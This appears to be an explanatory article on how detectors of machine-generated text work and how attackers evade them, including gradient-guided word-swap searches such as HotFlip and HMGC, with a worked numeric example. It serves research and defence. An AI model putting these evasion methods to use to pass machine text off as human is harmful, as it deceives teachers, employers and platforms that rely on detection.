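# Attacks on detectors of machine-generated text, and the role of the detector's gradient

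## What does a detector of machine-generated text compute?

A detector of machine-generated text takes a passage and returns a score for how likely it is that a language model wrote it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting one word or piece of a word after another. Work on detecting their output began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. Some people who use language models want the result to pass as human writing. Because a detector in service is a fixed function from texts to scores, they can search for wording that scores low.

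A detector's builder must decide what counts as machine-written. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) point out in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* that many detectors label whole documents and so assume a single author, human or machine. When a person and a model write together, the right label depends on what share of machine-written words one tolerates. The company GPTZero trains its detector on a third class, "mixed". Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPTZero* that with only two classes, a score of 50% could mean certainty that a model wrote half of the document, or even odds that it wrote all of it. Most published error rates are for the simpler case of a text written wholly by a person or wholly by a model.

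### From a passage to a verdict

A trained detector is a language model that has been fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled human and machine texts to classify new ones. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) built five such detectors from small, openly available models. The steps are easy to see in BERT, the oldest of these models. Suppose a passage begins "The committee will publish its findings in March."

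A tokenizer first splits the passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so common words get their own token and rare words are split into several. The detector then looks up each token's row in a large table. This row is the token's embedding, which in BERT is a list of 768 numbers. Tokens are discrete, so there is no token halfway between "findings" and "results", but embeddings are continuous, and every later step is arithmetic on them.

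The embeddings pass through a transformer, which in BERT is a stack of twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of information from the other tokens, and a small network transforms the result. By the last layer, the vector for "findings" carries information about the words around it. BERT also puts a marker token, which stands for no word, in front of every passage. The marker's final vector, h, serves as a summary of the whole text.

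One more step turns h into a score. The detector multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and gets a single number z. A logistic function converts z into a probability that a machine wrote the passage:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A z of −2 gives p = 0.12, 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and 5 gives 0.993. Baidya and colleagues' detectors compute two numbers, one for each class, and normalise them. For these detectors, z is the difference between the two numbers, and p is the same.

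The detector's operator must also choose a threshold, the score above which a text is flagged as machine-written, and it need not be 0.5. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) set theirs using only human writing. They scored about 80,000 documents labelled "human" that they had kept out of training, and chose the score that only 1% of them exceeded. For one of their detectors the threshold is 0.863, so a passage with p = 0.8 is not flagged, even though the formula makes a machine author four times as likely as a human one. The score p shouldn't be taken too literally as a probability anyway, because it depends on the mix of texts in training. GPTZero further corrects its detector's output before showing customers a result.

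### Loss and gradient

Training sets the weights using labelled texts. The detector computes p for each text, and a number called the loss measures how far p is from the label. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a machine text and −ln(1 − p) for a human one. For example, a human text with z = 2 has p = 0.88 and a loss of −ln(1 − p) = 2.13. With z = −2, its loss would be only 0.13.

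The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes when some number in the calculation changes slightly. If z falls by 0.1, from 2 to 1.9, the loss falls by about 0.09, from 2.13 to 2.04, so the gradient with respect to z is roughly 0.9. For cross-entropy, the exact value is p − y, where y is 1 for the label "machine" and 0 for the label "human". Here it is 0.88.

z depends on both the detector's weights and the text. In a simplified example, the detector has one weight, w = 1, and the text is one number, h = 2, with z = w × h. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, and the gradient with respect to h is 0.88 × 1 = 0.88. Training keeps the text fixed and moves the weight a small step against its gradient, say from 1 to 0.82, which lowers z to 1.64 and the loss to 1.82. The gradient with respect to h describes how the loss changes when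 the text changes and the detector stays fixed.

BERT has about 110 million weights, and a long passage has several hundred embeddings. As in the toy case, a single backward pass through the layers, called backpropagation, gives the gradient for all the weights and embeddings. The formula also works with a false label, so someone who wants a machine-generated text to pass as human-written can set the label to "human".

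A detector can learn any regularity that lowers its training loss, including accidental ones. Chatbots' answers tend to be longer than people's, so Baidya and colleagues paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length; otherwise their detectors could have scored well by counting words. Adam and colleagues found a public collection of scientific writing in which a human sample is all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the matching machine sample is typed normally. GPTZero removes such differences before training on a collection that includes 16 million news documents and 8 million web articles. Even with clean data, a detector's accuracy depends on the texts it was trained on. Baidya and colleagues trained detectors on one of two collections, with machine answers from ChatGPT in one and from Mistral-7B, a small open model, in the other. Their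 fine-tuned detectors were almost perfect on new texts from the same collection, but all did worse on texts from the other.

### Detectors that measure predictability

A likelihood-based detector runs the passage through an ordinary language model and records the probability of each token, so it needs no labelled examples. After "The committee will publish its", a model might give "findings" a probability of 0.2, whose natural logarithm is −1.6, and "wallpaper" a probability of 0.00001, whose logarithm is −11.5. The passage's log-likelihood per token is the average of these logarithms. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of minus that average, which is low for predictable text. Language models tend to generate probable tokens, so low perplexity counts as a sign of machine authorship.

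This simple measure produces both false positives and false negatives. Formulaic human prose is also predictable, and a model asked for a recipe in the voice of a tax inspector will produce words that look improbable without the request. Later methods try to correct for this by comparing the text with a baseline.

DetectGPT repeatedly replaces some of a passage's words with alternatives suggested by a language model, and measures how far the passage's log-likelihood falls on average. The fall should be larger for machine text, which tends to sit at a local peak of the generating model's probability, where almost any small change makes it less likely, whereas changes to human text can raise the probability as well as lower it. Fast-DetectGPT estimates a similar quantity from a single run of a model. The model gives a probability for every possible token at each position, so the detector can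 compare the actual token's probability with that of a typical alternative.

Binoculars uses two language models. It divides the text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other on the same text. An unusual subject raises both values, so the ratio stays low if the writing is still what a model would produce.

All of these methods work best when the scoring model resembles the one that wrote the text, but the makers of commercial chatbots do not publish their models for others to score with. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaDetectGPT* that log-probabilities alone can be suboptimal, and they add a component learned from data, so their method has features of both families of detector. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) describes a method that replaces plain likelihood with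 a reward score derived from small language models in the same model family. It beat Binoculars on the DetectRL benchmark. GPTZero is sometimes misclassified. The research institute Epoch AI describes it as relying on perplexity, but Adam and colleagues describe it as a deep network trained on labelled texts.

Two other methods need the cooperation of the company that runs the generator. In watermarking, the generator builds a statistical pattern into its choice of words, which a matching program can find later. Claude now adds a watermark to its text, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In stored-output lookup, the company keeps what its model has written and compares a suspect passage with the archive.

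### Counting the errors

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and its detection rate is the share of machine texts it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Researchers often fix the false-positive rate at 1% and compare detection rates there, because a false accusation can seriously harm a writer.

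AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no machine text at a low false-positive rate. For example, suppose that five of 100 human texts score above all 100 machine texts, and the other 95 score below them all. A random pair is in the right order 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a false-positive rate of 1% allows at most one human text to be flagged. The threshold must then lie above at least four of the five high-scoring human texts, and therefore above every machine text, so the detection rate is zero.

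Real detectors show milder versions of the same thing. Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, has also released a smaller open model. Visokay and colleagues tested this model on RAID, a public benchmark from 2024, and measured an AUROC of 0.939. But it caught only 72.0% of the machine texts at a threshold that gave 1% false positives on a separate set of human writing. Adam and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays and measured an AUROC of 0.835 and a detection rate of 41.9% at 1% false positives.

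A threshold's false-positive rate also varies with the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues applied the open Pangram model, at the same threshold, to web pages archived before 2022, when hardly any machine-generated text was online. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them. Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, flagged 2 of the 20,100 archived pages the team tested it on, and the open model had flagged neither.

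### Accuracy on unaltered text in 2026

The two most detailed accounts of commercial detectors come from their vendors: *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) and Adam and colleagues' paper on GPTZero. The GPTZero paper used 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts in each of five genres. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast generated the machine texts.

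Epoch AI independently tested the detector versions available in June 2026. The test used 495 passages that 99 well-known authors wrote before 2022, and 297 that three newer models generated from short, plain prompts. Two academic evaluations are larger but not fully independent. Rajendhran and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the Pangram report, averaged 19 evaluations. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) pooled 24 public datasets, and one of its authors works at Pangram Labs.

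| Detector | Tested by | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | Glickenhaus and colleagues (vendor) | 0.0041% | 99.66% |
| GPTZero 4.1b | Adam and colleagues (vendor) | under 1% | 97.4–99.7%, by genre |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 297 of 297 |
| GPTZero (May 2026) | Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 295 of 297 |
| Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 | Epoch AI | 19 of 495 | 296 of 297 |
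| Pangram 4 | Rajendhran and colleagues | 0.3% | 97.3% |
| Pangram 4.1 | Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 | about 97% |

Independent tests have confirmed that the best trained detectors make few mistakes on ordinary English prose of a few hundred words, but these tests are too small to establish very low false positive rates. If a detector produces no false positives on n human texts, the 95% upper limit on its true false positive rate is about 3/n. That limit is 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 1.5% for the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which also found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero. Confirming Pangram's rate of 0.0041% would take more than 70,000 human texts with no false positives.

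The vendors' figures need some care. Glickenhaus and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.9916, which is too low to come from the same texts and scores as their error rates. If 99.66% of machine texts outscore 99.99% of human ones, the AUROC is at least 0.996. The lower figure presumably comes from a harder set of texts or from a different score. In GPTZero's comparison, its rival Pangram 3.1 catches only 87.2% of machine-written abstracts, while Epoch AI found that a slightly later version missed none. The texts and versions differ, but each company's product does best in that company's own tests.

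Results also depend on which models wrote the text and in what language. Visokay and colleagues report that on RAID, whose machine texts come largely from 2023-era generators, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the open Pangram model had missed and 4% of those the open model had caught. These figures imply a detection rate of about 87%, well below any rate in the table. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that detectors can have blind spots for weaker, older models such as GPT-2. On Visokay and colleagues' non-English benchmark, Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of machine texts.

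Likelihood-based detectors have more trouble with newer generators. Binoculars had a detection rate of 72.7% on RAID, about the same as the open Pangram model. On the recent texts in GPTZero's tests, where it used two models from 2023 for scoring, it caught 22.4% of creative writing and none of the scientific abstracts at a 1% false positive rate. Its AUROC on the abstracts was 0.40, worse than chance.

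A general-purpose chat model, which belongs to neither family, can now match a trained detector. Desai and colleagues gave several such models a passage and one fixed prompt asking who had written it, without examples or further training. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged one of the 9,687 human ones, matching Pangram 4.1. Chat models have only recently become this accurate. GPT-4o, from 2024, labelled only 55% of the prose correctly on a smaller sample of the same data, where guessing would score about 50%.

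## What changes when someone tries to fool the detector?

The error rates above are for texts that nobody had altered to evade a detector. An evasion attack changes a machine-written text, or the model that writes it, until the detector classifies the text as human-written. The detector stays fixed while the attacker tries different changes, so the attacker can adapt to it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the order of moves matters. If attackers had to settle on a method first, the defender could collect samples of the recognisable kind of text it produced and train a new detector on them. A defender who goes first needs a detector that withstands every method anyone devises later, including methods that depend on the detector itself. In practice, vendors update their products and the two sides take turns,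 but the attacker moves last between updates.

An ordinary accuracy test estimates how often a detector errs on texts drawn from some collection, but an attacker searches for texts it gets wrong. Suppose a detector misses one machine-generated text in 300, and each rewording of a passage has the same independent chance of passing. An attacker who can check each version then has an even chance of finding one that passes within about 210 tries. Rewordings of one passage are not actually independent, so the true number could be much higher or lower. A search guided by the detector's output should still need fewer tries than a blind one.

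Zhou, He and Sun (2024), in *Humanizing Machine-Generated Content*, ran such a search, called HMGC, against a public detector whose gradient they could compute. Their figures imply that the detector caught 99.8% of the machine texts before the attack, with a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. After HMGC replaced some of the words, the detector caught 2.7% at the same threshold.

### The attacker's problem

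Let x be the original machine-written text, x′ an altered version, and p(x′) the detector's score for it. With the label set to "human", the loss is −ln(1 − p(x′)). The attacker looks for the x′ that solves this problem:

minimise −ln(1 − p(x′))

subject to d₁(x, x′) ≤ ε₁ and d₂(x, x′) ≤ ε₂

Here d₁ measures how much the wording differs from the original, and d₂ measures how much the meaning differs. The constants ε₁ and ε₂ are the largest changes the attacker will accept. Without these limits the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the text with any passage a person wrote.

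The loss falls whenever the score falls, so minimising one minimises the other. A text with p = 0.993 has a loss of 5.0. To pass at a threshold of 0.5, its loss must drop below 0.69, while at Rajendhran and colleagues' threshold of 0.863 it need only drop below 1.99. A text that barely passes will fail if the operator lowers the threshold slightly, so Biggio, Corona and colleagues recommend pushing the score as low as the limits allow in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017).

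HMGC searches over the text itself, replacing words one at a time. An attack succeeds if the detector's score drops from above the threshold to below it while the text stays close to the original. To count as close, each replacement must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces, and no more than 40% of the words may change. The passage around each replacement must also stay similar to the original according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into vectors so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. This last check is meant to block swaps such as "hate" for "like".

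In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) search over the weights of a rewriting model instead. If F is that model and θ stands for its weights, they look for the θ that makes the detector's loss on F(x) small, again with one limit on wording and another on meaning. Gradient descent does not handle strict limits easily, so they turn the limits into penalties and minimise a weighted sum:

total loss = α × (wording loss) + β × (meaning loss) + (1 − α − β) × (detector's loss)

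Raising α or β generally keeps rewrites closer to the originals, but doesn't guarantee this for any particular text. The rewriter can still drift further than the attacker would like if that lowers the detector's loss enough, so the team measured the overlap between originals and rewrites afterwards and adjusted the weights.

Other attackers set looser limits. In *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) allow a fixed share of the words to change, each to a substitute that a language model proposes. Another of their attacks can change the text's meaning, as long as the result is a plausible answer to the same question. These limits largely determine how strong an attack looks. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tightened the limits on a word-swapping attack to match human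 judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

### What the attacker can see

To solve the problem exactly as written, the attacker needs the detector's gradient. Many attackers have less than that.

| Access | What the attacker learns | Where this is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients (white-box) | How the loss responds to every part of the input | Published detectors |
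| Scores (black-box) | A number for each text submitted | Paid interfaces, free demonstrations |
| Labels only (black-box) | "Human" or "machine" for each text submitted | Services that show only a verdict |
| None | Nothing before the real submission | Internal tools of a university or platform |

White-box access is common because researchers publish their detectors. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2024) reports that OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, a model from 2019, was still popular in May 2024, with more than 159,000 downloads in three months. Meng and colleagues point out that someone who knows a private detector's architecture and has its training data can also train a near copy.

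Commercial services usually keep their parameters secret, but some return scores. Meng and colleagues obtained a probability for each text from Sapling's paid interface and Scribbr's free web page. Queries cost little. Meng and colleagues paid about $10 for 2,000 of them, and all the experiments on commercial detectors in *MASH* (2026) cost less than $20. A cap on the number of queries may hinder an attacker more than the price would, since one older word-swapping method needed 500 to 700 queries for a single text.

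*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) assumes a service that returns only labels. The attacker can see from a label whether a text has crossed the threshold, but not whether the latest change brought it closer. But with enough labelled texts, the attacker can train a surrogate detector and use its gradient in place of the hidden detector's.

Some attackers may have no access to the detector, such as a student whose university lets only staff run it, or someone who posts machine-written news on a social network that screens posts privately (the case Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues study). They must rely on changes that tend to work against detectors in general. For example, *EASE* (Zhou, Wong and colleagues, 2026) changes how the generating model samples its words, depending on how uncertain the model is at each point. This weakened several detectors without any feedback from them.

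In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much each level of access to a watermark detector helps an attacker. They set the false-positive rate at 0.1% and tried to remove several watermarks. For one common type, changing up to 10% of the words gave an evasion rate of 1.5% without access, 1.6% with yes-or-no answers from the detector and 72.2% with a score for every token. Rephrasing the whole text worked 70.4% of the time without access, 81.4% with yes-or-no answers and 99.9% with token scores. Access therefore helped most when the attacker wanted to change few words. The gap between access levels may be smaller for trained detectors, because a watermark detector adds up separate scores for the tokens, which makes it unusually easy to see which words to replace.

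### From spam filters to language

Long before chatbots existed, spammers disguised suspicious words or added harmless ones to get past filters. Biggio and colleagues described a general method for evading classifiers, in which the attacker uses the classifier's gradient to minimise its score while staying within a maximum distance of the original. Earlier methods had worked mainly on simple linear classifiers, but theirs also worked on neural networks. They tested it on filters for malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add content but not remove any. Attacks of this kind do not change the training data. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, treats them separately from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data before the classifier learns from it.

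Following the gradient can lead the search to inputs unlike anything in the training data. Training doesn't determine how such inputs should be scored, so they may not fool the real classifier. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the search towards known legitimate examples.

The subject became prominent through work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They found changes that people could hardly see, and many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data. Random changes did far less damage. A network still recognised 51% of handwritten digits after the team added so much random noise that people could barely read them, but it recognised none when the team used changes found by the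 search, which were about a sixteenth as large.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the difference with arithmetic. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight, with an average size of 0.1, and adds up the results. Changing one pixel by 0.05 moves the total by about 0.005. If every pixel changes by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the total, the changes add up to 3.9, enough to take z from 2 to −1.9 and p from 0.88 to 0.13. Random changes mostly cancel out. Neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and the gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel. The paper compares a classifier that does well on ordinary test data but fails on such altered images to a Potemkin village, a convincing false front.

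This method does not carry over directly to text. A pixel can become 5% brighter, but tokens are discrete. The gradient may point to a small change in a token's embedding, but usually no other token has the resulting embedding. The attacker has to replace the whole token, and the reader can see every replacement. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) observe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that swapping each word for a close neighbour does not solve this, because the sentences read oddly and a single wrong word can reverse the meaning. An attack on text therefore makes fewer and larger changes than an attack on an image.

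Researchers found ways around the difficulty within a few years. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) adapted the image methods to networks that process sequences. Alzantot and colleagues did not use the gradient. They used a genetic algorithm to find effective sets of synonyms, guided only by a classifier's scores. They reversed the classifier's label on 97% of film reviews by changing 14.7% of the words on average, for example "kids" to "youngsters". Volunteers still gave the altered reviews their original label 92.3% of the time.

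*Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (Wolff and Wolff, 2020) was an early study of how small changes to machine-generated text can fool a detector. Before any changes, a trained detector caught 97.44% of 5,000 GPT-2 texts. Misspelling a random 5% of the words cut the detection rate to 22.68%. Replacing certain letters with lookalikes from another alphabet cut it to 0.26%, although the text looked almost the same on the screen. Wolff and Wolff tested the detector only on machine-generated texts, so they reported no false-positive rate with these figures. Software can convert lookalike letters back before detection, but misspellings and unusual word choices are harder to undo.

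The lookalike letters made the text even less predictable than human writing. Wolff and Wolff had a small version of GPT-2 rank all possible tokens at each position from most to least probable. The actual token's average rank was 14 in machine text, 128 in human text and 371 in the altered text. They concluded that the detector had learned to recognise machine text and passed everything else as human. Inputs unlike the training data helped the attacker here, although Biggio and colleagues had treated them as a risk for the attacker.

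### How detectors differ from other text classifiers

A film review is positive or negative because of what it says. If an attacker changes "terrible" to "wonderful" and the classifier's label flips, the new label is correct. An attack on such a classifier must therefore preserve the text's meaning to cause an error. Morris and colleagues mention an exception. In a task that sorts passages into modern and early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

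Detection differs again because its label depends on where the text came from. A chatbot's essay is still machine-generated however thoroughly a program rewords it. The limit on changing the meaning exists because the attacker needs the essay to answer the question. If a person does the rewording, the label becomes doubtful, for the reasons Dycke and colleagues give about mixed authorship.

The attacker can therefore change far more than in the image experiments. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between attacks whose result must look identical to the original and attacks that need only preserve its content. Their example of the second kind is an illegal stream of a boxing match, whose viewers tolerate odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. The reader of a machine-written essay usually never sees the original, so the attacker can reorder the sentences or rewrite them all. The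 attacker can also change the model's instructions or the way it samples words before the text is generated. The result must still not look suspicious where it appears. A job application with one word in twenty misspelled may get past the detector but be rejected by the employer.

Most attackers also want only one of the two possible errors, which is for machine text to pass as human. Watermarks are an exception, because someone may want to forge one and blame a company for text its model never wrote. In Milis and colleagues' tests on the watermark described above, word edits forged the watermark in 0.2% of human texts when the attacker had no access to the detector, and in 56.3% when the attacker had token scores.

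An ordinary evasion attack leaves human texts untouched, so the false-positive rate at a given threshold does not change. An operator who monitors only that rate will not notice the attack. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues reproduce this situation by choosing each detector's threshold on unattacked texts, for a false-positive rate of at most 5%, and keeping it fixed when the attacks begin. An operator who learns of an attack can lower the threshold, but this produces more false positives.

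## How does the detector's gradient show which words to change?

The detector's gradient shows how small changes to a token's embedding affect the detector's score, but an attacker can only replace whole tokens. HotFlip, a method for attacking text classifiers, therefore treats replacing a token as moving from one embedding to another.

### The first-order rule

Let e be the embedding of one token in the passage, and let g be the gradient of the loss for the label "human" with respect to e, which has one entry for each number in e. If the embedding moves from e to e′, the effects add up to roughly

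change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

The dot stands for multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. This is a first-order approximation, which uses the slope of the loss at the starting point and leaves out curvature. It is almost exact for a tiny movement, but the attacker sets e′ to the embedding of another token, which may lie far away. The attacker then looks for the swap with the most negative result.

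In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) derived the rule for a classifier that reads text letter by letter. They represent each letter as a list with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 everywhere else. Changing an "a" to a "b" subtracts 1 from the place for "a" and adds 1 to the place for "b", so the predicted change is the derivative for "b" minus the derivative for "a". An embedding is such a list multiplied by the embedding table, so the chain rule gives the formula above. Later papers, including *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), state the formula directly for embeddings.

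HotFlip raises the loss for the correct label, while the attacker here lowers the loss for the label "human". With only two labels, both aims favour the same swaps because both require lowering z.

The rule takes far less computation than testing every swap. A passage of 300 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 give 15 million possible swaps, and measuring each one exactly would take 15 million runs of the detector. The rule needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient at all 300 positions. Each estimate is then a dot product, and all 15 million take about 11.5 billion multiplications, fewer than BERT needs to process the passage once.

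### A worked example

In a simplified example, a detector represents each token by two numbers instead of 768. It averages the embeddings in a passage to get (a, b), then computes z = 4a − 2b. The passage has four tokens, with embeddings (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3). Their average is (0.6, 0), so z = 2.4 and p = 0.917. The loss for the label "human" is 2.487.

The gradient with respect to z is p − y = 0.917. Each token makes up a quarter of the average, so raising its first number by 1 raises z by 1, and raising its second number by 1 lowers z by 0.5. By the chain rule, the gradient at each token is 0.917 × (1, −0.5) = (0.917, −0.458).

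Suppose the vocabulary contains a token with the embedding (0.2, 0.4). Replacing the first token with it changes the embedding by (−0.8, 0.4). The rule predicts a change in loss of −0.8 × 0.917 + 0.4 × (−0.458) = −0.917. The new average is actually (0.4, 0.1), which gives z = 1.4 and a loss of 1.620, so the real change is −0.866. Another candidate, (0.9, −0.6), is closer to the original token, but the rule predicts that it would raise the loss by 0.183, so the attacker can reject it without running the detector.

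After the first swap p is still 0.802, so the attacker recomputes the gradient and continues.

| Swap | Predicted change in loss | Real change | z afterwards | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token to (0.2, 0.4) | −0.917 | −0.866 | 1.4 | 0.802 |
| Third token to (0.1, 0.4) | −0.642 | −0.583 | 0.6 | 0.646 |
| Second token to (0, −0.1) | −0.452 | −0.393 | −0.1 | 0.475 |

The passage now passes as human at a threshold of 0.5, although three of its four tokens are different. Every prediction slightly overestimated the fall in loss, because the loss curve flattens as z falls. The errors would have been larger if the attacker had used the original gradient for all three swaps, which would have predicted a total fall of 2.292 when the real fall is 1.842.

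In this example the rule still ranks the candidates correctly, because every swap changes z through the same simple average. With a transformer, the rule may rank them incorrectly.

### Where the approximation fails

The gradient is reliable near the original token's embedding, but most other tokens are not near it. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to find tokens that make language models malfunction, attributes the errors of earlier methods to this distance and searches only among nearby tokens.

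In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) attacked search systems that retrieve passages by comparing vectors, and compared the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with the true ranking. The gradient's top-ranked token was the best one 9% of the time, and its predictions were within the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than picking at random from a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, but an attacker who always used the top-ranked token would usually miss the best swap.

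Good swaps can also rank much lower. *ADAPT* (2026), a study of prompts that activate particular features inside a language model, recorded how the gradient ranked the swaps that lowered the loss. These swaps were disproportionately common near the top of the ranking, but they were spread almost evenly across the middle. The gradient systematically undervalued some tokens that lowered the loss.

The usual remedy is to use the gradient to shortlist tokens and then measure the loss for each one. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* runs the model with each of the 50 best-ranked tokens at each position. This takes more forward passes than relying on the gradient alone, but far fewer than 50,000 per position.

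The rule can also be wrong when several words change, because it estimates each swap as if the rest of the passage stayed the same. For example, if a detector reacts to two stock phrases only when both occur, removing either one is enough to stop the reaction, but adding the two estimates counts that benefit twice. In a transformer, attention means that any swap can alter the gradient at every other word.

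Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradient after every change and use beam search, which keeps several partly altered versions of the text and makes further changes to the best ones. With ten versions and 30 changes, this takes about 300 forward and 300 backward passes. Measuring every possible swap exactly instead would take 4.5 billion forward passes for the 300-token passage above.

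When the detector is very confident, an attacker who watches the score p also sees almost no progress. At z = 9.2, p is 0.9999, and a swap that lowers z by a whole point only lowers p to 0.9997. The loss for the label "human" avoids this problem because its gradient with respect to z equals p, which stays near 1 while the detector is confident that a machine wrote the text. The loss for the label "machine" has a gradient of p − 1, here −0.0001, which shrinks the gradient at every token by the same factor. The tokens keep their ranking until rounding errors obscure the differences between them, but any formula that adds the gradient to another quantity can give wrong results.

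A model's owner can also make the gradient misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) altered a classifier of film reviews so that its gradient pointed to the first word of the text. HotFlip then typically wasted its first swap on that word. It changed 31.7% of the original classifier's predictions with one swap, but needed two swaps to change a similar share of the altered classifier's predictions.

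Finally, the formula doesn't account for grammar or meaning, so the token with the most negative estimate can be a fragment of a word, a name or a piece of punctuation. This matters less for Ebrahimi and colleagues' main results, which come from changing letters, because readers can usually still understand a word with a wrong letter. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto switched their classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. With at most 10% of the letters changed, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. People's median accuracy at labelling the articles fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% after the changes.

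Swapping whole words was much harder. For a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace very common words. With one or two swaps per review, they found 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. The limits on wording do not explain the whole gap, because the task and the number of permitted changes also differed. But the result shows why later attacks on detectors seldom take a replacement directly from the gradient.

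### HMGC: the gradient chooses where to change the text

HMGC, the 2024 attack by Zhou and colleagues, uses the gradient only to decide which words to replace. A masked language model, trained to fill gaps in sentences, proposes the replacements.

The attack gives each word an importance score with two parts. The first is the norm of the gradient at that word, calculated by adding the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A large norm means that the loss is sensitive to moving the word's embedding in some direction. The second is how much the text's perplexity rises when the word is removed. Zhou and colleagues included this part so that the attack would disturb the words that keep the text predictable. The score is a weighted sum of the two parts, with a weight of 0.2 on perplexity.

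The norm contains less information than HotFlip's rule. In the toy example it is 0.917 + 0.458 = 1.375 at all four tokens, so it doesn't show which one to change first. In a transformer the norms differ from word to word, but they still don't show which replacement to use, so an attack has to choose it another way.

HMGC goes through the words in order of importance. For each word, it uses the masked model to find likely replacements, tries each one in the passage and runs the detector on the result. It keeps the replacement that lowers the detector's score the most, if any does, subject to the limits described earlier on part of speech, meaning and the number of changes. If the text still scores above the threshold after a round, HMGC ranks the words again and starts another round.

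The white-box target was a public detector built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and trained on answers from people and ChatGPT. HMGC reduced the share of machine-generated texts that the detector caught by 97%. Paraphrasing whole passages with the model DIPPER reduced that share by 2%, and asking the chat model LLaMA-2-7B to rewrite the text reduced it by 7%. Replacing words with a masked model's suggestions, without HMGC's search, reduced it by 4%.

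The comparison with DIPPER shows how much it helps to target a particular detector, but not how much of that gain comes from the gradient, because HMGC also tests its candidates on the detector and keeps going until the text passes. The simple masked-model replacement took 0.1 seconds per text and HMGC took 9.25, which suggests that HMGC searches much more.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the detector's AUROC fell from 99.63% to 51.06%, close to chance. Each figure equals the average of two rates at one threshold: the share of human texts that the detector passed, about 99.42%, and the share of machine texts that it caught, 99.84% before the attack and 2.70% after it. The same calculation reproduces the figures for the other attacks. The "AUROC" therefore seems to come from the detector's yes-or-no verdicts instead of its scores, and the 51.06% mostly reflects the fall in detection.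 It does not show whether the altered texts still tended to score higher than human ones. If they did, a lower threshold would have caught some of them.

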